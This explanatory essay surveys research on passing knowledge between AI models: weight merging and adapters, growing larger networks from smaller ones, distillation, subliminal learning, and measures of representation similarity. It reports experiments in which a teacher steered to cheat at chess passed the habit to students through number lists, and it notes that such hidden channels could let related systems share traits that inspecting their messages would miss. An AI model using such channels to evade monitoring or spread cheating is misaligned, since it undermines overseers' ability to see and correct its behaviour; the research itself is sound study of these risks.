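*MeMo* (2026) uses this formula to merge models that have each memorised a different collection of documents. Setting every λ to 1/K gives the plain average, which weakens each copy's contribution. Setting every λ to 1 keeps the contributions at full strength but makes them more likely to disrupt one another, an effect called interference.

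Suppose learning the billing job raises a weight by 0.4, and learning the warehouse job lowers it by 0.1. The plain average raises it by only 0.15, even though the warehouse job may not need that weight. A method called TIES discards each copy's smallest changes, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example, it would keep the full 0.4. Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. *ReasonAny* (2026) applies neither source's change to a weight that matters to both.

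Merging does relatively little damage to what the original model knew. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models retained this knowledge better, especially when the λs were small, because their weights stayed close to the original ones. Models merged with DARE retained less of it. However, small λs also weaken the new knowledge that the merge is supposed to combine.

*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) found that merging pairs of copies trained on different data beat the average performance of the two on all eight tasks, though merging all the models from different fields at once was harder. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found that merging generally worked better in larger models, up to 64 billion weights. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, the merged model did nearly as well as the specialized models.

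*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the trend more precisely. With nine specialists, the merged model's loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, presumably in part because larger models predict text better even without merging. The paper also found that merging five or six of the nine specialists gave roughly 85 to 90% of the improvement from merging all nine. If each specialist contributed only knowledge of its own field, the gains should have been spread more evenly, so some of the benefit probably comes from what the specialists have in common.

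Averaging can fail when the copies train separately for too long. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) trained specialists in fields such as mathematics and code for different lengths of time, then merged them. The original 4-billion-weight model scored 61.6% on mathematics, and the mathematics specialist scored 78.0% after its best training time. Plain averaging gave 64.8% when the specialists had trained for a quarter of their best time, but only 20.3% when they had trained for five times as long as was best. At the smallest size, 0.8 billion weights, the merged model lost nearly all its mathematical ability once the specialists had trained for three times their best time.

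Methods that discard some of the changes, like TIES and DARE, worked better after long training, and increasingly so in larger models. This is encouraging for superintelligent systems, which would probably be very large. Still, a company that plans to merge its copies by plain averaging would do better to merge them early, before they have fully learned their jobs.

### Whether separately learned facts survive

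Most of these results concern broad skills, such as mathematics, that the original model already had to some degree. Merging knowledge that only one copy has is a harder test, and closer to the challenge from the 2023 debate, which was to combine a network that has learned fact X with another that has learned fact Y into one that knows both.

An early, discouraging result came from *Fuse to Forget* (2023), which trained models to do a task while also picking up shortcuts, unreliable rules that happened to work on their training data. When two models had learned different shortcuts, averaging them preserved the skill they shared and erased the shortcuts. The paper presents this as a way to remove biases, but averaging doesn't distinguish shortcuts from useful knowledge, so it could also erase the insurer's rule about misordered dates.

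In *Will it Merge?* (2026), researchers trained a separate specialist on each example, merged the specialists, and checked which examples the merged model still got right. The best predictor was how much knowledge of the example the original model already had. Merging therefore seems to work best for knowledge that the copies have little need to share, because the original model already had much of it.

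The most detailed tests use adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed model. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of several hundred documents, using a model with 8 billion weights. For each question, they averaged the adapters for the documents that a search system picked as most relevant. They also trained a single adapter on all the documents together. The model answered without seeing any of the text.

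| Questions about | No adapter | Best-matching adapter | Adapters for the top three matches, averaged | One adapter trained on all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings reports | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| IT support notes | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 | 40.0 |

After averaging, the model did hardly better than it had with no adapter. The same happened with questions about long stories and articles. The score fell from 70.8 with one document to 44.2 with ten, while a model that had never been given the text scored 43.6. Larger adapters made almost no difference, and more sophisticated merging methods didn't improve the results significantly.

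The test was harsh in one way, because many of the averaged adapters came from documents unrelated to the question, and averaging three adapters cuts each one to a third of its strength. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) left out the unrelated documents. They trained one adapter per research paper, asked questions that drew on one to five papers, and merged only the adapters for those papers. Answer quality still fell with every adapter they added.

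In another experiment, Back and colleagues compared five methods of merging adapters. TIES was the most reliable. DARE did badly, perhaps because it drops changes at random and loses facts as a result. One method failed completely because it added the adapters at full strength, and scaling them down mostly fixed it. *Mostly Reading* (2026) likewise found that the choice of method matters little once the merged adapters have the right strength. This makes it less likely that a better formula alone will solve the problem.

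The results were more mixed when Back and colleagues split a long text into parts, trained an adapter on each, and merged the three that seemed most relevant to a question. With one 8-billion-weight model, the merged adapters scored 46.3% on a reading test where the evidence tends to be in one place, slightly better than the 44.1% from a single adapter trained on the whole text. They did worse than the single adapter on a test that requires connecting distant parts of a story, scoring 21.2 compared with 25.8.

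When the model also had the full text to read, merged adapters raised its score on the first test from 72.9% to 76.3%. But *Mostly Reading* argues that when the model can see the text, its scores mostly reflect how well it reads and are a poor measure of what the adapter has stored.

The most favourable result comes from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which considers a hospital, a newsroom and a software company that all want to add their own facts to one model without sharing their documents. In one experiment, two contributors each trained a copy on a separate set of facts, and the merged model could recall 86.6% of the combined set.

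Other versions of the experiment went much worse. In one, the researchers gave each contributor different layers of the network, so that no two contributors changed the same weight. Before the merge, the contributors recalled 35% and 39% of their own facts. Afterwards, recall fell to 23% and 15%. With four contributors, it fell to the level of guessing. The changes could not have overwritten each other, but they still interfered when the network ran, because the facts all followed one sentence template and differed only in the names. A model often scores a newly memorised answer only slightly above the alternatives, so a small disturbance from another contributor's changes can make it choose a wrong one. Methods like *ReasonAny*, which keep two sources from changing the same weight, would not prevent this.

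These experiments show that merging can fail long before copies develop the different concepts that the opposing view describes. The adapters in Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiment all belonged to the same unchanged model, and each had learned from a single document. The contributors in *In-Cell Learning* interfered with each other because their facts were so similar in form. However, most of the models had about 8 billion weights. Skills merge more successfully in larger models, so facts may too.

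Instead of merging adapters, a company can keep them separate and attach the right one for each question, which is close to Sotala's picture of minds that trade skills as modules. Back and colleagues tested this on a long list of invented names and phone numbers. Several small adapters stored far more of the list than one large adapter of the same total size, as long as the system always picked the correct one. On research papers, with a standard search method choosing the adapter, the separate adapters sometimes did worse than a single adapter trained on everything. Rakotonirina and colleagues had more success storing documents in specially trained KV caches. Placing these side by side raised the score on questions about patient records from 70.8 with one document to 83.2 with ten.

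### Whether merged facts can be used together

A merged model must also be able to combine facts that its copies learned separately. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position*. They trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived, then combined the adapters and asked where a person's spouse lived. The facts were false, so the model couldn't have known them already. Accuracy stayed below 10% in models of 3 billion to 70 billion weights, and the largest model got 5.9% right. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

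Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a proof about a very simple one-layer transformer. An adapter that stores a person's spouse changes the model's output whenever the input resembles a question about that person's spouse. The question "Where does this person's spouse live?" partly resembles the questions that each adapter was trained on, so both adapters change the output at once. The model outputs a blend of the two answers instead of using the first to look up the second. Changing the strength of each adapter doesn't help. Real models have many layers and could in principle do the two steps in sequence, but the experiments suggest that they mostly don't.

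A single model often fails at the same task, so merging is not the only cause. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two facts from separate documents completely failed to combine them unless they could write out their reasoning. They had some success if both facts had appeared in the same document or in the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar result for a population of 100,000 individuals. Often, a model could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but could not answer when asked for the birthday of that person's friend.

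The difference appears when models reason in writing. Chen and colleagues note that written reasoning helps single models whose weights were all fine-tuned on both facts, whereas the adapters they combined did poorly even with it. The comparison is inexact because full fine-tuning changes many more weights than an adapter does, but it suggests that merging adds a difficulty of its own.

Newer methods haven't removed this difficulty. Some systems use a second network, a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce an adapter for it without further training. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) tested whether a model could combine a fact in such an adapter with one in its own weights. When the adapter held the first fact, the model gave the intermediate answer 97% of the time but the final answer only 0.25% of the time. When the first fact was in the prompt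 and the adapter held only the second, the model gave the final answer 55% of the time. Putting one fact into words therefore made the two much easier to combine, even within a single system. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes combining the hypernetwork's internal summaries of several documents before it produces an adapter, which avoids merging finished adapters.

Chen and colleagues did find one remedy, which was to add worked examples to the training of both adapters. These showed how to answer a two-step question about other people by writing out each step. Accuracy rose to between 74% and 95%, depending on the model. It was still between 43% and 92% when the examples used different pairs of relationships from the test questions, such as where a person's spouse had studied. These figures are for Arrow, a method that adjusts how much each adapter is used according to the words in the question,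 so plain averaging might not do as well. The examples also helped much less when the facts to be combined were about invented people and places. But they contained none of the facts that the model later had to combine, so a developer could give the same examples to every copy without knowing in advance what each would learn.

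## Experiments that pass knowledge to a successor or a different model

Merging requires two models of the same design, so it can't help a developer whose next model is larger or comes from another company. Developers can also pass on a model's knowledge in two other well-tested ways, by building the new model from the old one's weights or by training it to imitate the old one's outputs.

### Growing a larger network from a smaller one

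*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to enlarge a network without changing any of its answers, two years before Jilk wrote that developers retrain enlarged networks from scratch.

Suppose a unit in one layer feeds the next layer through a weight of 6. To widen the layer, an engineer adds a second unit with the same incoming weights and gives each of the two an outgoing weight of 3. Both units produce the same number for any input, so the next layer receives the same total as before. To deepen the network, the engineer inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged. Further training then uses the extra capacity, and a little random noise lets the two matching units start to learn different things.

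The larger network starts with everything the smaller one had learned, and the transfer takes little longer than copying a file. In tests on an image classifier, a widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner. A more general method, in which a student of any design learned to predict the teacher's activations, gave no worthwhile speedup. The quick method therefore works only if the successor keeps its predecessor's basic design.

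Language models can grow in a similar way. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes training a small model with a quarter of the intended layers on 10 billion tokens, stacking four copies of it, and continuing to train. In the paper's tests, a 7-billion-weight model built this way needed 194 billion tokens, about a third fewer than the 300 billion an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. Widening the small model instead did not reduce the number of tokens needed. The developers of LongCat-Flash, a large Chinese model, also started from a stacked half-size model. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the loss of such models rises at first, presumably because stacking changes the network's answers, and then falls faster than it does from a random start.

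In both cases the small model had only begun its training, so the larger one did most of the learning itself. A superintelligent system's predecessor would presumably be fully trained. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied this case by doubling the layers of a 3-billion-weight model at different points in its training, then giving every enlarged model the same amount of further computing. The model enlarged latest in training averaged 46% at its first test. A model of the same size that started from random weights reached only 39% by the end.

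They then grew a 17-billion-weight model to 70 billion weights in two stages. It scored 64.2%, compared with 58.0% for a model that started from scratch and received the same additional computing. The advantage shrinks if the comparison includes the computing already used to train the smaller model. In tests on the 3-billion-weight model, growth did about as well as training the larger model from scratch with the same total computing, or slightly better. So the benefit of growth is mostly that it reuses the smaller model's training, which saves a lot of computing for a developer who already has such a model.

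Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, used models of up to 1.2 billion weights to find the point at which inherited weights stop helping. Doubling a model's size gave the most reliable benefit. The benefit shrank as they enlarged the model further, and beyond some size training from scratch was just as good. The benefit also faded if the larger model trained for more than about 20 tokens per weight, which today's developers commonly exceed.

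Their best method multiplied the inherited weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise to everything, so it did not preserve the old network's answers. The enlarged models still regained the small model's loss within a few steps, and they ended up better than models grown with the *Net2Net* method, whose duplicated units tend to stay too alike. A successor can therefore inherit most of its predecessor's knowledge almost at once. Jilk's claim is more accurate as a description of what developers may choose to do, since the old weights offer little advantage to a much larger model that will train for a long time.

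### Teaching a model to imitate another

Developers can also use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In the classic version, both models first give every possible answer i a score zᵢ, then turn the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

T is the temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose the warehouse instance gives a supplier's next delivery a score of 6 for arriving on time, 3 for arriving late and 0 for not arriving. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student can now learn that a late delivery is more likely than a missing one, which it could hardly learn from the bare answer "on time". It trains on a mixture of two losses:

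loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the correct answers) + α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the divergence between the two models' probabilities at temperature T, and α sets the weight given to imitation. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures.

The simplest way to pass knowledge between language models is to train the student to predict text written by the teacher. Any model can learn from any other this way, but each token shows the student only one of the teacher's choices. Training on full probabilities shows the student the probability the teacher assigned to every token in the vocabulary, but the two models' vocabularies must match at least in part. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distilled between model families in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and could use only the tokens that matched in both vocabularies.

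In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The student then reduces

loss = average over all positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. On-policy training covers those situations because it uses the student's own output. It can also work with very little text. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy training to pass on a preference for an animal, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

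The amount of computing depends heavily on which model is larger. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) relates a student's loss to the sizes of both models and the amount of text each trains on, and estimates the total cost as

cost ≈ 3 · F(student) · D_S + F(teacher) · D_S + 3 · F(teacher) · D_T

F is the computing needed to run a model on one token, and training takes about three times as much. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens that the student and teacher train on. The last term disappears if the teacher already exists. The table applies the formula to teachers of different sizes, assuming that F is proportional to model size and that both models train on the same number of tokens. One unit in the table is the computing needed to run the student on one token.

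| Situation | Student's training | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Existing teacher, ten times larger | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| New teacher, ten times larger | 3 | 10 | 30 | 43 |
| Existing teacher, a tenth of the size | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.1 |

Distillation from a smaller predecessor adds only about 3% to the compute needed for each token. Distillation from a much larger teacher adds much more, so it saves compute overall only if the student needs far fewer tokens or many students share the teacher. Either way, the student must still be trained, so distillation is much slower than copying weights.

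### Students that score well and still disagree

A student model trained to imitate a teacher rarely matches it exactly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a student's predictions could differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student was capable of matching them exactly. In one experiment, where both models were image classifiers of the same design, adding artificial images to the training data made the student agree with the teacher more often but lowered its test accuracy.

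Later results differ on how much a student's agreement with its teacher matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never agreed with the teacher 100% of the time, but those trained on small datasets gained more from distillation when they agreed more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that how well a student language model performed was only weakly related to how closely its reasoning matched the teacher's.

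A good test score is therefore poor evidence that a particular piece of knowledge was passed on. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they get different questions wrong. A student of the hospital instance might do well on billing questions without having learned about the insurer that rejects misordered dates. Imperfect imitation can be useful, though, because a successor that copied its predecessor perfectly would also copy its errors. Students sometimes become more accurate than a teacher of the same design.

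### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer things that nobody intended to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal, and it may mention owls when asked about something else.

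Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. When the researchers shuffled the numbers among the replies of a small GPT-4.1 model, keeping the numbers but destroying their order, much less of the preference passed to the student. The numbers therefore didn't work like a simple code in which certain numbers stand for owls.

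Two later papers suggest how a list of numbers can carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that this shift slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires a similar shift. Consistent with this, when researchers could not make a model prefer an animal by shifting its activations directly, a preference for that animal did not transfer through numbers either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer. This suggests that the transfer depends on accidental connections in the weights, which two models share only if they have a common origin.

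### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the simplest case. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step, d, that lowers its loss on some task. The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on other data, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let J be the table that lists how much each output on those data changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by J · d. If the student minimises the squared difference, its step is

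s = η · Jᵀ · (J · d)

and the overlap between the two steps is

d · s = η · |J · d|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. Since d lowers the loss on the teacher's task, s must lower it too or leave it unchanged.

An example with two weights shows why the starting weights matter. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (3, −1). The student is then trained to match only the sum of the teacher's weights, which is 2. Its two weights rise equally until they reach (1, 1), which moves it partly in the teacher's direction. A student that started at (4, 4) would reach the same sum by lowering both weights, which on balance is the opposite of the teacher's change.

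Real training takes many steps, and the proof covers only the first. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps in a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

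Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, the direction that improved the student's imitation also slightly improved its digit recognition. The overlap between the directions that improved each skill averaged only 0.0075, where 1 would mean they were the same. When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, digit recognition fell to 10%, but the student still learned to match the spare outputs as well as before.

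Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They found that transfer required a shared starting point, and that the number of spare outputs limited how much was transferred. They also explain why random noise works better than real images as training data. Noise affects all parts of the network, while a set of similar images may miss the parts that the task relies on.

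Sharing starting weights isn't always enough, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer weakened when training took the teacher very far from those weights. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student with the same starting weights imitate only the teacher's answers about digits. The student picked up essentially none of the confusion with small convolutional networks, a common design for images, but about 41% of it with a narrow network of a simpler design. A trait can transfer only if it affects the outputs that the student imitates.

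### How far the effect extends

Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is in language models. Many experiments train only a LoRA adapter, which limits the changes to each table of weights to a few independent directions. The number of directions is called the adapter's rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was a fragile side effect of adapters.

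Feng and colleagues traced the pattern to the use of one step size for every rank. When they tuned the step size separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. The effect doesn't depend on adapters, though it may need much more data without them.

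Complex traits were hard to transfer at first. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in only one of four models, and failed for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from the base model's 27% to 95%. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests reached 60%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on lists of numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

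They also transferred a skill that the student lacked. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have read about, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The student trained on the teacher's lists of words and answers to ordinary requests, after the researchers removed all digits and any words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula, and none when it learned only from the text.

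Tang and colleagues measured how much of the effect depends on a shared start. They used 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, a family of open models. Some versions shared their random starting weights, and some were trained on the same text in the same order. They trained students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
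|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Two models therefore don't strictly need to start from the same weights, but most of the effect disappears when they don't. Much of it also disappears when they start from the same weights but train separately from the beginning. This suggests that the longer diverged copies spend apart, the less they can pass to each other through the hidden channel.

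With on-policy distillation, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with a common start had no consistent advantage. But the student's training signal included the probability that the teacher gave to the word "bear", even when the word never appeared in the text. In a related test, the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the training signal. Almost nothing then passed from the 160-million-weight model to one with 410 million weights. Much of what passes between unrelated models may therefore be ordinary meaning that the text filter missed.

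Preferences hidden in ordinary written answers also pass between model families. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work which found that these answers contain subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language models can often spot them.

### What the hidden channel means for the two arguments

Subliminal learning supports the case for fast sharing because it shows that related models can learn more from each other's outputs than the words or numbers convey to anyone else. One copy's ordinary writing might pass a skill to another copy even if the first can't describe that skill. This is most likely to work between systems with a recent common ancestor, which can also merge their weights most easily.

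This result also supports the opposing case, because the same list of numbers gives one model a preference for owls and has almost no effect on another. That fits Wolfram's guess that low-level patterns would be useful only between nearly identical individuals. But the result is evidence only that the models encode concepts differently. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both have a concept of an owl, and they differ in which numbers become slightly more likely when that concept is active.

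The channel is also a very inefficient way to share knowledge deliberately. The teacher that predicted a random network trained on 50,000 direct examples five times. Its student trained on 260,000 unrelated examples twenty times and learned much less. A developer who wanted to pass on the skill would do better to send the original 50,000 examples. The channel matters more because it is hard to block. Two systems with a common ancestor may pass on habits that neither mentions, so inspecting their messages would not reveal everything they share.

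### Whether new knowledge joins the old

A network grown by the *Net2Net* method initially gives the same answers as its predecessor, including to questions that require combining several facts. It inherits the connections between facts as well as the facts. Distillation and fine-tuning don't guarantee this. A successor that learned from its predecessor's text would probably have the same trouble combining facts as the models in Shi's experiments, unless the text included worked examples of combining them.

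A student's knowledge can also be narrower than its teacher's. The letter-counting student of Dubiński and colleagues was right about 60% of the time when the answer was between 0 and 10, the range its teacher had trained on, but only 11% of the time outside that range. The student that predicted a random network did better. The share of variation it explained fell only from 38% to 29% on inputs unlike those its teacher had trained on. A student can also learn one part of a skill without another. The student that learned only from the teacher's text always answered in the right format, four numbers separated by commas, but the numbers were no better than guesses.

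New learning may also stay tied to the situation where it happened. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always with the same opening instruction, which told the student that it was Qwen. The student named the wolf 50% of the time with that instruction and 13% of the time without it. Work skills might generalise better than a preference learned from numbers, but a company that trains a successor under one set of instructions should check that the successor can use what it learned under others.

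Direct questions can also fail to detect what a student model has learned. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the animal they had learned to prefer when they wrote about everyday subjects.

New training can make a model forget earlier facts, as in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, and can also harm its general abilities if the training material is narrow. When Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on number lists for longer, the students acquired more of the teacher's preference but became worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students became worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference, so the narrow material caused the decline rather than the trait. The same procedure barely affected the larger OLMo models, which had a billion weights.

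The usual remedies are to keep practising old material or to limit how far the weights can move. Zhang and Chen used the first when they taught their teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They kept training it on digits and other clothes at the same time, so that it would not lose those abilities. For the second, a developer can add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights w₀:

loss = (loss on the new material) + λ · |w − w₀|²

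A larger λ protects more of what the model already knows but limits how much it can learn. LoRA adapters involve a similar compromise. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training with adapters often teaches new tasks less well than full training, but causes less forgetting.

In their own experiments with 10,000 lists of numbers, students with high-rank adapters barely acquired the teacher's love of cats, but they acquired it strongly when the researchers added a penalty that kept the adapters small. The researchers suggest that a constrained student has to find a simple way to imitate its teacher, and that adopting the teacher's preference is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. If the same holds for other traits, a developer who limits changes to a model's weights to protect its existing knowledge may also make the model more likely to pick up unintended habits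 from a related teacher.

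## Measurements of how alike independently trained models are inside

Subliminal learning shows that unrelated models use different codes, but the case for divergence also requires that they have different categories. Researchers can check whether they do by showing two networks the same items and comparing their activations.

### Comparing codes that don't line up

The tenth number in one model's list of activations usually doesn't correspond to the tenth number in another's, and the lists may have different lengths. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each model represents as similar or different. If one model represents a car as similar to a bus and unlike a dog, they check whether the other model does too.

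The simplest measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, a researcher finds the k items that each of two models places closest to it, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The average over all n items is 1 if the lists always match, and about k/(n − 1) if they are unrelated.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, a paper that Hinton co-wrote, introduced it for comparing networks. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of items i and j in the first model. To calculate it, shift the activations so that each one averages zero over all the items, then multiply the lists for i and j entry by entry and add up the results. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same for the second model. Then, adding over all i and j:

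CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Suppose two models each represent six things by a single number:

| | Car | Bus | Dog | Cat | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Second model | −1 | 1 | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 |

Both models place the car next to the bus, the dog next to the cat and the apple next to the pear, so their nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the first model puts the animals between the vehicles and the fruit, while the second puts the vehicles in the middle, so their CKA is only 0.26.

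If the second model had instead used the first model's numbers with every sign flipped, or all of them doubled, CKA would be 1, because rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale don't affect it. Other linear changes can affect it. Kornblith and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by any linear change would be useless for wide layers, because it would give the same score to any two networks with at least as many units as there are test items. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out a linear converter.

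Stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's activations. An engineer joins the first half of one network to the second half of another with a small trained layer, often a table of numbers like M, and leaves everything else unchanged. The usual score, described in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), compares the joined network's performance with that of the network that supplied the second half. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that measures in the same family as CKA put a limit on the joined network's error.

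But stitching can succeed for the wrong reasons. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed activations from a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another. The combined network could still be highly accurate, even though an early layer normally receives very different input. They suspect that the trained layer joining the two networks finds unfamiliar inputs that happen to produce the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes joined networks that exploit clues in the data which neither original network had learned to use. In that case, the joining layer has learned part of the task itself instead of getting it from the first network.

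### Evidence that models converge

Networks of the same design become much alike even when they start from different random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared five such image classifiers and found that each layer most resembled the layer at the same depth in the others. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks were more similar. But when networks learned from different sets of images, only their early layers matched. Early layers mostly detect edges and other simple patterns, while later ones respond to whole objects, so this is some evidence that different experience produces different categories.

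Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained in different ways, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. In one test, they compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more kinds of visual task were more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the overlap only reached 0.16, so even the best pairs agreed on average on fewer than two of the ten neighbours tested per item. Chance alone would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement with some noise or as poor agreement.

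A year later, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more striking result for models that all process text. A text embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a whole passage, mainly so that search software can find passages with similar meanings. The paper introduced vec2vec, a system that converts one model's embeddings into another's without any matched examples. For each pair of models, vec2vec received a million embeddings from each, with the two sets computed from different passages.

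The converter learns to turn both models' embeddings into a common format, and from there into either model's format. During training, other networks learn to tell converted embeddings from real ones, and the converter improves until they can't. An embedding converted to the other model's format and back must also end up close to the original, and conversion must preserve the similarities between passages. When Jha and colleagues removed any of these requirements in a test on one pair of models, the converter stopped working.

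They then converted embeddings of new texts and checked how often the closest of 8,192 real embeddings (800 for tweets) was the right one. The table gives the range across pairs of models. The models in the last column were all built on BERT, an early language model from Google.

| Texts | Models built on different networks | Models built on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% | 99–100% |
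| Tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Patient records | 1–60% | 46–100% |

On the familiar texts, the BERT models' embeddings matched 99 to 100% of the time without conversion, presumably because the models shared starting weights. The other models' embeddings almost never matched without conversion.

This is the best evidence against Yudkowsky's apple example, because the two embedding models never processed the same passage and could still be aligned using only the way each arranged its own passages.

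However, training the converter took many passages. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of embeddings available from one model in one pair, the converter was right 81% of the time with 50,000 embeddings but only 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best converter. When one of the two models was CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%.

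The patient records are the most important test of whether converters work outside the examples used to build them. Accuracy fell sharply, but even 1% is far above the one in 8,192 expected from guessing, and the converted embeddings preserved some information about diseases that the training passages never mentioned. Accuracy may have fallen because the models organise medicine differently, or because the converter had hardly any medical text to learn from. Training a new converter on medical records would help distinguish between these explanations.

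### What holds up under closer measurement

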